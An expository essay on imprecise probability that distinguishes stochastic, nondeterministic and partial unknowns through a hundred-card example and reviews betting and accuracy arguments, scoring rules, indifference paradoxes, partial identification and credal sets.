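# Representing what is unknown without a single probability: nondeterminism and partiality

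## Three kinds of unknown and one example

Imprecise probability covers ways of representing uncertainty without assigning one exact probability to every event. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers use these methods when they have too little information to settle the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of how strongly a person should believe that the Earth's surface will have warmed by more than four degrees on average by 2080. Someone might answer 0.75 but have no reason to prefer it to 0.75001 or 0.7497. By contrast, the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin is exactly 0.75, because three of the four equally likely outcomes include a head. For the climate question, nothing comparable determines the third decimal place, or arguably even the first.

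A different problem arises when a question has no answer. For example, a computer program that never stops has no final output, so there is no output to have a degree of belief about.

### Probability and probabilism

The alternatives all depart from ordinary probability, which works as follows. An outcome is one complete way that things could turn out, and Ω is the set of all outcomes. An event is a set of outcomes. For a die roll, the event "an even number" is the set {2, 4, 6}. A probability measure p assigns each event a number from 0 to 1, with p(Ω) = 1. If events X and Y can't both happen, the probability that either happens is p(X) + p(Y). On a fair die, each face has probability 1/6, so "an even number" has probability 1/2.

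The conditional probability of X given E is p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E). Conditioning on E removes every outcome in which E is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Given that the die shows an even number, a six has probability (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays £6 on a six and nothing otherwise has an expected value of £1.

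Probabilism is the view that a rational person's degrees of belief, or credences, form a probability measure. For a finite list of possibilities, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three requirements: no credence is negative, the credences in the separate possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. Most Bayesians add a rule for learning called conditionalization, under which a person who learns E and nothing else replaces each p(X) with p(X | E).

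The most influential argument for probabilism concerns betting. Suppose someone has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 together and exactly one of them pays, so the buyer loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. James Joyce argues from accuracy instead. He claims that for any set of credences that breaks the rules of probability, another set is closer to the truth however things turn out.

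The betting argument, at least in this form, assumes that a person already has one number for each claim, and it shows how those numbers must fit together. It leaves open whether the person should have a single number at all. As the entry on imprecise probabilities notes, various arguments for precise probabilism assume that a person ranks any two options, or any two events, one way or the other. The philosopher Mark Kaplan thinks it is sometimes a mistake to demand this. In his view, a complete set of preferences commits a person to a definite number for every hypothesis, which fails to give the evidence its due when the evidence is poor.

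### Two meanings of epistemic conservatism

Kaplan's complaint is a form of caution about belief, and one name for such caution is epistemic conservatism. Unfortunately the phrase already has an owner. In epistemology it usually names a family of views about keeping the beliefs one has, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* sorts into three varieties:

- Differential conservatism: a person may stay with a hypothesis after learning of rivals that the evidence supports equally well.
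- Perseverance conservatism: a person may keep a belief until some particular reason for dropping it turns up.
- Generation conservatism, the standard version: holding a belief gives it some measure of justification.

The encyclopedia prefers the label "doxastic conservatism" for all of these, precisely because so many theses share the other name.

The sense that matters for representing the unknown is instead to claim no more than your information supports. Researchers on uncertainty call this the principle of least or minimal commitment. Klawonn and Smets (2013), in *The Dynamic of Belief in the transferable belief model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices*, describe it as never giving a proposition more support than one can justify. Destercke and Dubois, in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions*, treat it as basic to several formal alternatives to a single probability, including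 imprecise probability. A related view in philosophy, evidentialism, holds that sound beliefs reflect only the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* notes that this arguably conflicts with standard Bayesianism, where much depends on the prior, the credences a person has before getting any evidence.

The two kinds of conservatism can conflict. Someone who has believed for years that a firm is honest, but has forgotten why, may keep the belief under perseverance conservatism, whereas under least commitment, having held it for years does nothing to support it. From here on, "epistemic conservatism" means only least commitment.

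### The hundred cards

A pack has 100 cards. Of these, 40 are red and 30 are blue. Another 20 are each red or blue, but we aren't told how many are red. The last 10 have no colour. Someone draws one card at random. What is the probability that it is red?

That question involves three kinds of unknown. The draw involves *stochasticity*, because the possible outcomes have known probabilities, 1/100 for each card. The colours of the 20 cards involve *nondeterminism*, also called Knightian uncertainty, because one of several answers holds and the answers have no probabilities attached. The 10 colourless cards introduce *partiality*, the possibility that a question yields no answer.

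Let k be the number of red cards among the 20, which can be any whole number from 0 to 20. The probability of red is (40 + k)/100 and the probability of blue is (50 − k)/100. As k goes from 0 to 20, the probability of red rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and the probability of blue falls from 0.50 to 0.30. The lowest and highest values for each color are its lower and upper probabilities. Each k gives one probability measure, and the set of these measures, usually with all their mixtures included, is a credal set.

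Whatever k is, the probabilities of red and blue add up to exactly 0.90, but the two ranges alone do not show this. Someone who kept only the ranges might think the total could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.10. The same is true of the best-known earlier version of the 20-card example, the urn Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, as does the probability of yellow, but the two always add up to 2/3.

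The 0.10 missing from the cards' total is the undefined mass, the probability that there is no answer. It is known exactly, because the pack has exactly 10 colourless cards and the draw is fair. An assignment like "red 0.48, blue 0.42", which behaves like a probability measure but has a total below 1, is a subprobability.

If a reader mistakenly classifies the 10 cards as "colour unknown", all 10 could be red, and the upper probability of red rises to (40 + 20 + 10)/100 = 0.70.

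| Event | Correct reading | Colourless cards misread as "colour unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| Blue | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Red or blue | exactly 0.90 | exactly 1 |
| No colour | exactly 0.10 | 0 |

The lower figures are still correct despite the mistake, but the upper ones are not. The wider ranges come with a false certainty in the third row that the card will have a colour, even though they may look like the cautious choice.

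The opposite mistake is to treat the colours of the 20 cards as a matter of chance, call them half red and half blue, and report 0.50. The error for this question is at most 0.10, but it can be far larger for others. Assuming that a fair coin decides each card's colour gives a probability of about one in a million that all 20 are red, and 96% that between 6 and 14 are, though nothing known about the pack supports either figure.

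Gürtler and Kaminski (2026) give an example in *noDice*, a programming language for models that mix chance with nondeterminism. A plane is coming in to land while a vehicle crosses the runway from left to right. At each of three time steps, the vehicle goes either slow, with a 50% chance of moving to the next position, or fast, with a 75% chance. Nothing is known about how it picks its speed. A sensor reports the true position nine times in ten and otherwise reports a random position. It reports the vehicle left of the runway, then on the runway, then right of it. Given these readings, the greatest probability that the vehicle is still on the runway, over all the ways it might pick its speeds, is about 3.6%. Replacing each choice of speed with a fair coin flip gives about 2.2%, which understates the worst case by more than a third. Gürtler and Kaminski warn that in general there is no bound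 on how much this substitution can understate the worst case.

### Telling an open answer from a missing one

The 20 cards and the 10 are easy to mix up because both would leave blanks in a table of colours. The difference is that each of the 20 is certain to be red or blue, although neither "it is red" nor "it is blue" is certain on its own. Even "it is red or blue" is not certain for any of the 10.

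Database researchers found the same ambiguity in blank entries. Imieliński and Lipski (1984) worked with blanks that meant "value at present unknown (but the attribute applicable)". This meaning fits the 20 cards exactly, but not the 10, to which the attribute does not apply.

Treating both at once by adding a third truth value, "unknown", beside true and false gives the wrong answer for the 20 cards. Suppose "it is red" and "it is blue" are both unknown, and the value of an "or" sentence depends only on the values of its parts. Then "it is red or blue" is also unknown, although it is certainly true. *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* attributes this kind of error to confusing truth values with states of information. Each card has a colour, even when somebody doesn't know it.

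A third value is more defensible for the 10 colourless cards, because they have no colour to discover. Logicians who allow terms that refer to nothing give up the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement of the form "A or not A" is true, and *Truth versus information in logic programming* (2013) treats that loss as expected. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) likewise describes undefinedness in one three-valued logic as a value in its own right, rather than an external lack of information. But it then recommends the same logic for claims that are "still not yet determined", which sounds much more like the 20 cards than the 10, so the distinction is evidently hard to maintain even within one paper.

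The computer scientists David Gries and Fred Schneider preferred to keep two truth values rather than add a third. They put a guard in front of any statement that might be undefined, so that "y/y = 1" becomes "if y is not 0, then y/y = 1". The method is sound, but it hides the difference at issue. "If the card has a colour, it is red or blue" is true of all 100 cards, so the test has to use the sentence without its guard.

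In practice a person may not know whether a question has an answer. If nobody had checked the 10 cards for colour, the correct upper figure for red would have been 0.70, and the undefined mass would have ranged from 0 to 0.10. The 0.70 figure is wrong for this pack because the 10 cards are known to be colourless.

### The order of work

*Combining nondeterminism, probability, and termination* (2020) joins the three kinds in one mathematical structure. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) listed all three as requirements for models of the world in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals that sought mathematical safety guarantees for AI systems. In the programme's thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) equates nondeterministic uncertainty with Knightian uncertainty and probabilistic uncertainty with Bayesian uncertainty. In the 2026 version, which has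 the same title, Ammann still asks for a framework that can represent both. When an applicant asked what "partiality" meant, ARIA answered "partial function" in its *Clarification questions*, meaning a rule that gives no value for some inputs. Partiality can come from a computation that never ends or from a contradiction.

It is best to start a new problem by looking for a canonical measure, one that symmetry, known frequencies or evidence single out so clearly that reasonable people would agree on it. The shuffled pack gives such a measure for the draw, and if it also gave one for everything else, ordinary probability would be enough. Unknowns without a canonical measure need to be sorted into open answers and missing ones before choosing any mathematics, because the choice depends on which kind they are. The next steps are to choose a representation for each part and combine the parts into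 one model.

We can update on evidence only after building that combined model. Gürtler and Kaminski show that, once there is evidence, the choice that makes an event most probable within one part of a program may not make it most probable in the whole program. The decision comes last and may still be hard. For example, someone might be offered a £50 ticket that pays £100 if a card drawn from the hundred is red and nothing otherwise. The expected gain lies anywhere between a loss of £10 and a profit of £10, depending on how many of the 20 uncounted cards are red.

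## Testing whether a single probability measure is justified

Some defenders of a single best guess think that the arguments from betting and from accuracy show that rationality requires one exact probability measure in every case. If it did, nobody would need to ask whether a particular problem supplies a canonical one.

### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the betting argument in the 1920s and 1930s, treated a degree of belief as a price at which a person will both buy and sell a bet. Suppose someone's degrees of belief about a football match are 0.50 for a home win, 0.30 for a draw and 0.70 for "home win or draw", which should be 0.80, the sum of the first two. If each ticket pays £100 when its outcome occurs, a bookmaker can make three trades with this person that cost them £10 however the match ends.

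| The person's trade | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "home win" for £50 | +£50 | −£50 | −£50 |
| Buys "draw" for £30 | −£30 | +£70 | −£30 |
| Sells "home win or draw" for £70 | −£30 | −£30 | +£70 |
| Total | −£10 | −£10 | −£10 |

If prices form a probability measure, no package of bets at those prices can lose money in every outcome. Under that measure, each bet has an expected value of zero, so any package of them does too. A package that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected value.

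The argument assumes the person will take all the bets together and that an extra pound is worth the same to them whether they are winning or losing. Most importantly, it assumes they buy and sell at the same price. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler point out that real bookmakers charge more for a bet than they think it is worth, while gamblers look for bargains. With the hundred cards, a cautious person might pay at most £40 for a ticket that pays £100 on red, and ask at least £60 to sell one. Each trade they accept has an expected value of zero or more, however many of the 20 uncounted cards are red, so no package of these trades can lose in every outcome.

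At £50 this person will neither buy nor sell. Adam Elga has argued that such refusals can make someone miss a sure profit when bets arrive one after another, but that is a problem about how to choose. For a finite list of outcomes, the betting argument shows that at least one probability measure must make all of a person's accepted trades fair or better, but not that there is only one such measure.

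### The accuracy argument

De Finetti later replaced the bookmaker with a penalty. A person announces a number for each claim and pays more the further the numbers are from the truth values, 1 for true and 0 for false. James Joyce used the same mathematics without the money, arguing that accurate beliefs are valuable for their own sake.

A common penalty for inaccuracy is the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances from the truth. Take the person from the earlier example who has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If the claim is true, the penalty is 0.25² + 0.30² = 0.1525. If it is false, the penalty is 0.75² + 0.70² = 1.0525. Lowering both credences by 0.025, to 0.725 and 0.275, makes them add up to 1 and reduces the penalty in both cases, to 0.15125 if the claim is true and 1.05125 if it is false.

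The Brier score is *strictly proper*, meaning that a person whose credences form a probability measure expects a worse score from announcing any credences other than their own. If someone believes a claim to degree p and announces q, the expected penalty for that claim is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (2021) gives a general theorem for strictly proper scores that meet a technical condition about infinite penalties. For each set of credences that breaks the rules of probability, there is a probability measure that scores better however things turn out.

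The argument depends on the choice of score. Plain distance from the truth, without the squaring, is also a natural measure of accuracy. With that measure, the penalties for a claim and its negation, added up over the two possible cases, total 2 whatever the credences are. No pair of credences can therefore beat another in both cases, and the argument fails. Defenders object that plain distance rewards exaggeration, since someone with credence 0.75 expects the smallest penalty from announcing 1. This is a good reason for someone who collects forecasts to avoid plain distance. However, using the objection as a premise in an argument for probabilism assumes that 0.75 and 0.25 are acceptable credences.

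### Scoring a range

In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for forecasts that give a range, consisting of a lower and an upper probability.

No continuous score can be strictly proper for probability ranges. Suppose each range gets one penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't. If two ranges had the same penalty when the event happens, one of them would do at least as well as the other in both cases, so a forecaster who believed the other could switch without risk. A strictly proper score must rule this out, so it must give every range a different penalty when the event happens. No continuous function can do this, because ranges vary in two dimensions, at their lower and upper ends, while penalties vary in only one.

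Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the result and ask which assumption to drop. Dropping continuity doesn't help, because the score would have to jump almost everywhere. Joyce would drop the assumption that one number can measure the inaccuracy of a range. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to drop the requirement that rational people regard their own belief as the only rational one. Scoring rules for ranges then exist, but given some other plausible conditions, each rule always gives a range the same score as one number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, "anywhere from 0 to 1" always gets the same score as 0.5.

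According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb see the impossibility result as one more reason to reject imprecise credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler agree that a range offers no advantage if accuracy is all that matters in a belief, but reply that the case for ranges was always about evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin scores of times and found it fair is in a different position from someone who has never seen it. A score that depends only on the belief and the next toss can't reflect that difference. So the theorem limits what scores can do, but leaves open whether the evidence supports a single number.

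Without a single probability measure, it is harder to reward forecasters for reporting honest ranges. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, scored intervals anyway. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) gives the penalty as the width of the interval plus 2/α times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. With α = 0.1, an interval from 200 to 300 and a true value of 320, the penalty is 100 + 20 × 20 = 500. But a forecaster with a single exact measure can also work out the best interval to submit, which leaves a probability of α/2 on each side, so the interval shows how spread out the measure is and needn't express any doubt about the measure itself.

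Konek instead counts two kinds of error: accepting gambles that lose and passing over gambles that win. A score can penalize losses more heavily than missed gains, which allows cautious ranges of probabilities. Konek wants every consistent set of measures to be unbeaten on at least one such score, but has so far proved only part of this.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives a strictly proper score for ranges of probabilities, which relies on communication between the forecaster and the person who will use the forecast. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 0.6 and 0.8 may be unable to rank two possible reports, because each has the better expected score under some of the probabilities in the range. The forecaster can rank them if the user explains how they will combine those probabilities, for example by averaging them or by preparing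 for the worst. The user picks this rule at random and reveals only how likely each rule was to be picked, so that the forecaster can't tailor the report to a known rule. The earlier impossibility result still applies if the two people don't communicate.

### What makes a measure canonical

Neither argument produces a number, so the number has to come from the problem. Physical symmetry is the clearest source. John Norton, in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), distinguishes having no reason to favour one outcome over another from knowing that every fact in favour of one has a matching fact in favour of the others. Someone who has measured a die and found it to be a balanced cube has evidence that each face has probability 1/6, while someone who has heard only that an object has six faces lacks that evidence, even though they also have no reason to favour any face.

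Stable frequencies can also justify a single probability. If someone draws from the hundred cards 1,000 times, replacing the card and shuffling each time, and gets red 480 times, the probability of red is about 0.48, give or take 0.03. It is worth checking that the first 500 draws and the last 500 give similar figures, and that the next draw will come from the same pack in the same way.

Data can also be so plentiful that people's different priors hardly matter. The simplest model of this treats a prior as imaginary coin tosses added to the real ones. The probability of heads on the next toss is then the total number of heads divided by the total number of tosses.

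| Imaginary tosses | Before any data | After 3 heads in 10 | After 300 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 9 heads in 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 9,000 heads in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

After 1,000 real tosses, the people in the top two rows almost agree, while the stubborn person in the bottom row is still far from them. Convergence theorems, such as the one David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, show that if people rule out the same events at the start and keep receiving the same evidence, each must be certain in advance that they will eventually agree. But these theorems put no limit on how long this will take. The practical test is to update the whole range of priors that reasonable people hold on the existing data, and see whether the answers are close enough for the decision at hand. For something that has never happened, such as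 a catastrophe caused by AI, there may be little data to use.

### The principle of indifference

If there is no known symmetry and there are too few data, the traditional fallback is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that we have no reason to rank. John Maynard Keynes, who named it, also described its main weakness, which is that the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. The principle gives France a probability of 1/3, but if we list the possibilities as France and the British Isles, it gives France 1/2.

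Joseph Bertrand's 1889 puzzle has the same structure. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The triangle's sides are half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre.

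- Choose two points on the circle at random and join them. If we place a corner of the triangle at one of these points, the chord is longer when the other falls on the opposite third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose a radius, pick a point along it at random, and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there. The chord is longer when the point is in the inner half, so the probability is 1/2.
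- Choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The chord is longer when the midpoint lands in a smaller disc with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every side length is equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 cm is 1/2. But the volume can be anything up to 8 cubic centimetres, and if every volume is equally likely, the probability of the same event is 1/8. People who estimate the risk from AI by counting its possible goals also have to choose what to treat as equally likely.

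The physicist Edwin Jaynes replied that these problems contain more information than they seem to. The chord puzzle doesn't mention the circle's exact size or position, so the answer shouldn't change if we move the circle or make it slightly larger. Only the method that gives 1/2 meets this condition. It also matches what happens if someone throws long straws at a circle on the floor without being able to aim, because such throws have the same symmetry. A machine that spins a pointer twice to choose two points on the circle would instead produce long chords 1/3 of the time.

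Harold Jeffreys used a similar idea for quantities such as lengths and times. If the choice of units shouldn't matter, the probability density of a length s must be proportional to 1/s. This resolves the cube problem if the sides range from 0.5 cm to 2 cm, because the probability of a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2 whether we start from lengths or volumes. But if sides can be arbitrarily close to zero, the density integrates to infinity, so no probability measure has this density.

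Norton adds that a change of units is not a perfect symmetry. If one person measures a time in minutes and another measures it in seconds, both know that the second figure will be 60 times the first. Even perfect symmetries can conflict. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1. Replacing x with 1 − x gives an equally good description, and a measure unchanged by this replacement puts half its probability below 0.5. Replacing x with 1 − √(2x − x²) also gives an equally good description, since the formula undoes itself when applied twice. A measure unchanged by this second replacement puts half its probability below about 0.293. A measure unchanged by both must put no probability between 0.293 and 0.5, and Norton proves that conflicts like this leave no probability anywhere. Invariance therefore works best when we know enough to limit which symmetries apply.

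Jaynes also advocated maximum entropy, the rule of choosing the most evenly spread measure that fits what we know, meaning the one with the largest value of −Σ p log p. For a die whose long-run average is known to be 4.5 instead of 3.5, the rule gives a probability of about 0.05 to a one and 0.35 to a six. It makes good use of known averages, but its answer depends on how we list the possibilities. If we apply it to the three possible results of drawing from the hundred cards, it gives 0.45 to red, 0.45 to blue and 0.10 to colourless. If we apply it to the colours of the 20 uncounted cards, each one is red with probability 1/2, and the probability of drawing red becomes 0.50.

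### Spaces with no uniform measure

Sometimes no uniform measure exists. Suppose someone has picked a whole number and we want to give every number the same probability. The probabilities would then add up to either zero or infinity, when they should add up to 1. This assumes countable additivity, the rule that probabilities add up even over an infinite list of separate events. De Finetti was willing to drop this rule and add only finitely many probabilities at a time. Every number can then have the same probability, zero, but many different measures satisfy this condition. For example, it doesn't determine the probability that the number begins with the digit 1. The share of such numbers among those up to n can't determine it either, because that share keeps moving between about 1/9 and 5/9 as n grows and has no limit.

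A related problem arises with unknown functions, such as the temperature at every moment of a year. Describing a function can take infinitely many numbers, so the possible functions form a space with infinitely many dimensions. In ordinary space, Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume, and moving a shape doesn't change its measure. Nothing like it exists in infinitely many dimensions. In such a space, a ball of radius 1 has room for infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4, one along each axis. If moving a ball doesn't change its measure, the small balls all have the same measure, so the large ball's measure is infinite unless theirs is zero. Statisticians do use probability measures on such spaces, such as those for random paths, but they must choose how smooth and how variable a typical path should be.

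Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior for predicting sequences of data. Each program that could print the data on a chosen general-purpose computer gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits, so shorter explanations count for more. The weights depend on the computer. If a translator between two computers takes 100 bits, their priors can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Solomonoff's defenders reply that this factor stays fixed as the data grow, so both priors eventually predict well for any sequence that a program can generate. They also insist on choosing the computer before seeing the data, so that no one can pick one to suit a favourite theory. These are good replies for long sequences, but when there is little data, the answer to a single question may depend mostly on the choice of computer. Also, no program can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly.

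### Norton's argument about neutrality

Norton attributes these paradoxes to the assumption that complete ignorance must be a probability measure, not to the principle of indifference. Suppose that exactly one of A, B and C is true, and we are so ignorant that we give each the same degree of belief, I. We are also equally ignorant about A and "B or C", so "B or C" must have degree I as well. Additivity then requires that I = I + I, so I must be zero. But then the degrees for A, B and C would add up to 0 instead of 1.

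Norton reaches the same result through negation, using a coded message and two code books. Each number stands for a statement in one book and for its negation in the other, so 6 might mean "sea" in one and "not sea" in the other. If we know nothing about the message, learning that we had the wrong book shouldn't change how strongly we believe message 6. "Sea" and "not sea" must therefore get the same degree of belief, and Norton shows that every other statement that could be true or false must get it too. A probability measure can give 1/2 to both "sea" and "not sea", but it can't give 1/2 to every such statement at once.

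Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, argues that a single measure confuses a lack of support for a claim with support for its negation. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, gives the example of asking whether *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. If we treat 20,000 plausible word counts as equally likely, each has a probability of 1/20,000. We are then 99.995% sure that the play does not have 16,633 words, even though we have no evidence against that number.

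Steven Weinberg predicted the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space, by starting with equal probabilities for all the values that would allow life and then giving more weight to values that allow more galaxies. Norton objects to the equal starting probabilities because, if existing theories don't constrain the value, the observed one should have neutral support, not a low probability.

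Benétreau-Dupin replies that we can keep probability and represent neutrality with a set of measures. The set works like a committee in which each member holds one measure. The committee as a whole doesn't lean either way if each member who believes a claim to degree 0.9 is matched by another who believes it to degree 0.1. The set of all probability measures gives every uncertain claim the full range from 0 to 1, which meets Norton's conditions.

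Such a committee can't learn, because for any given amount of evidence, some members barely change their probabilities, and the range remains 0 to 1. Benétreau-Dupin therefore recommends "near-ignorance", which uses a wide range but leaves out the members that respond least to evidence. Norton later reported similarly in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no calculus can start from complete neutrality and still allow non-trivial learning from new evidence. So complete neutrality isn't a probability measure, but anyone who wants to learn has to start with something less neutral.

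### A probability over probabilities

A natural response to a set of measures is to assign each one a probability, called a second-order probability. If we don't know how many of the 20 uncounted cards are red, we could give a weight to every number from 0 to 20. For a single draw, this reduces to one ordinary measure, because the probability of red is the weighted average of (40 + k)/100, where k is the number of red cards among the 20.

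| Weights on k | One draw is red | Two draws are both red |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every number from 0 to 20 | 0.50 | 0.254 |
| A fair coin decides each card's colour | 0.50 | 0.251 |
| Half the weight on 0 and half on 20 | 0.50 | 0.260 |

In the right-hand column, someone puts the first card back and shuffles before drawing again. The differences in that column show that a second-order probability carries extra information. With it, a person can learn about k from repeated draws and distinguish a well-tested coin from an unfamiliar one. But for a single £50 bet on red, all three rows give an expected gain of zero.

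A defender of a single best guess can accept all this, since one bet requires only one number. But that number is justified only if the weights are. If we give equal weight to the numbers from 0 to 10 and none to the rest, the probability of red becomes 0.45. We could assign probabilities to the different sets of weights at a third level. Giving 1/2 to the narrower set and 1/2 to equal weights on all 21 numbers would produce 0.475, but nothing we know about the pack supports that number either.

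### Ranges that more data cannot narrow

Repeated draws from the pack would eventually reveal how many of the 20 cards are red. But if those 20 cards were in sealed envelopes that nobody opened, we would learn nothing about their colors even after a million draws. The economist Charles Manski developed the theory of partial identification for problems like this, in which the available evidence limits an answer to a range and more evidence of the same kind never narrows it.

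A survey with missing answers is a simple example. Suppose 70% of the people in a random sample reply, and 60% of those say yes. Those who say yes make up 42% of the sample. The 30% who didn't reply might all have said no or all have said yes, so the overall share of yes answers lies between 42% and 72%. A larger sample would give more precise estimates of the reply rate and the share of yes answers among replies, but the range would still be 30 percentage points wide.

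Convergence theorems don't help here. If one person thinks 20% of the non-responders would say yes and another thinks 80% would, their overall estimates are 0.48 and 0.66. The replies are equally probable on both views, so even a million more would change neither estimate. The two people rule out the same events at the start, so they will come to agree about future replies, but not about the people who never reply.

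The problem is worse for the effects of a treatment. Each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so we never see how the same patient would have done otherwise. If the outcome is recovery or no recovery, Manski's range for the average effect without added assumptions always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so the data alone never show whether the treatment helps or harms. A randomised trial changes this by making the two groups comparable.

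Survey researchers often assume that non-responders are like responders, which reduces the range to a single value, 0.60. The assumption may be reasonable, but researchers can't test it with the replies they have. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. The other way to narrow the range is to collect a different kind of evidence. If interviewers reached half of the non-responders and 40% of those they reached said yes, the range would shrink to between 0.48 and 0.63.

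## Representing open alternatives with sets of probabilities

The survey range of 0.48 to 0.63 summarises many probability measures, one for each way the people the survey did not reach might have answered. A set can also contain answers without probabilities, and computer scientists have worked with such sets since the 1950s.

### Every run or some run

A nondeterministic program can continue in more than one way, and the program doesn't specify which. Its result is a nonempty set of possible answers. Edsger Dijkstra introduced an influential notation for such programs in 1975. One of his examples finds where a function takes its largest value. If f(0) = 3, f(1) = 7 and f(2) = 7, the program may return 1 or 2, so the set of answers is {1, 2}.

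On the *demonic* reading, a program meets a requirement only if every possible run meets it, as if an opponent made the open choices. On the *angelic* reading, one successful run is enough, as if a helper made them. Dijkstra's program meets the requirement "return a place where f is largest" on both readings, but meets "return 2" only on the angelic one.

Apt and Olderog (2023), in *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands*, find the angelic reading in the automata that Michael Rabin and Dana Scott described in 1959. This reading suits searches, such as Robert Floyd's 1967 program for placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The program picks a row for each queen and abandons the run if two queens clash. Failed runs don't count, and the successful ones together give every solution. The demonic reading suits guarantees, because people who rely on a guarantee can't control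 which run they get.

Dijkstra at first assumed that a program would never ignore an available option forever. A day later he called this a mistake, because a proof that a program stops might then depend on the fairness of its choices. Omitting this assumption is a form of epistemic conservatism.

### Adding chance

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which has measurable probabilities, from uncertainty, which has none. A program that tosses coins and makes open choices contains both. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) calls the smallest expected payoff of such a program its demonic value and the largest its angelic value. To find either, we work backwards from the final payoff, averaging at each coin toss and, at each open choice, taking the smaller value for the demonic case or the larger for the angelic. If there are no open choices, the two values are equal.

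A ticket that pays £100 if a card drawn from the hundred is red has a demonic value of £40 and an angelic value of £60. The opponent is only a device for calculating the demonic value. The worst pack for someone with a ticket on red is the best pack for someone with a ticket on blue, so the demonic reading doesn't describe a belief about what the pack is like.

For a payoff f, which assigns an amount of money to each outcome, a credal set such as the one for the hundred cards has two expectations:

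- The lower expectation L(f) is the smallest expected value of f under any measure in the set.
- The upper expectation U(f) is the largest.

The lower probability of an event A, written L(A), is the lower expectation of a ticket that pays 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't. The upper probability U(A) is the ticket's upper expectation.

The lower and upper probabilities satisfy U(A) = 1 − L(not-A), a rule called conjugacy. Every measure p in the set has p(A) = 1 − p(not-A), so p(A) is largest when p(not-A) is smallest. For payoffs in general, the rule is U(f) = −L(−f). The pack has at least 30 blue cards and exactly 10 colourless ones, so L(not red) = 0.40 and U(red) = 0.60.

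### Convexity and independence

Most writers require a credal set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two measures in it. The expected value of a payoff under an average lies between its expected values under the two original measures, so adding averages never changes L or U. Cozman, in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, explains the usual preference for the largest set with given bounds as a "least commitment" strategy, because that set excludes no measure the bounds allow.

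Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended credal sets from the 1970s, had another reason. He thought that someone torn between two measures should keep every possible resolution of the conflict open, and he counted every weighted average of the two as a possible resolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* says it is unclear why he singled out these averages.

Convexity can destroy judgements of independence. Cozman gives an example from Richard Jeffrey, adapted here to two bent coins from the same machine. Either each coin has a 1/3 chance of heads or each has a 2/3 chance. The tosses are independent in both cases, so the chance of two heads is 1/9 or 4/9. Averaging the two measures gives 5/18, or about 0.28. But each coin then has a 1/2 chance of heads, so independence would require 1/4. The tosses are dependent under the average because the first is evidence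 about how the machine made both coins.

Levi replied that the bounds on expected values stay the same, so we can take averages whenever it is convenient. A common compromise, *strong independence*, requires independence only in the original measures and then adds their averages. This can give strange results. Suppose two coins are either both certain to land heads or both certain to land tails. The tosses are technically independent under each measure, since the chance of two heads is 1 × 1 or 0 × 0, yet anyone who sees one coin land knows how the other will land.

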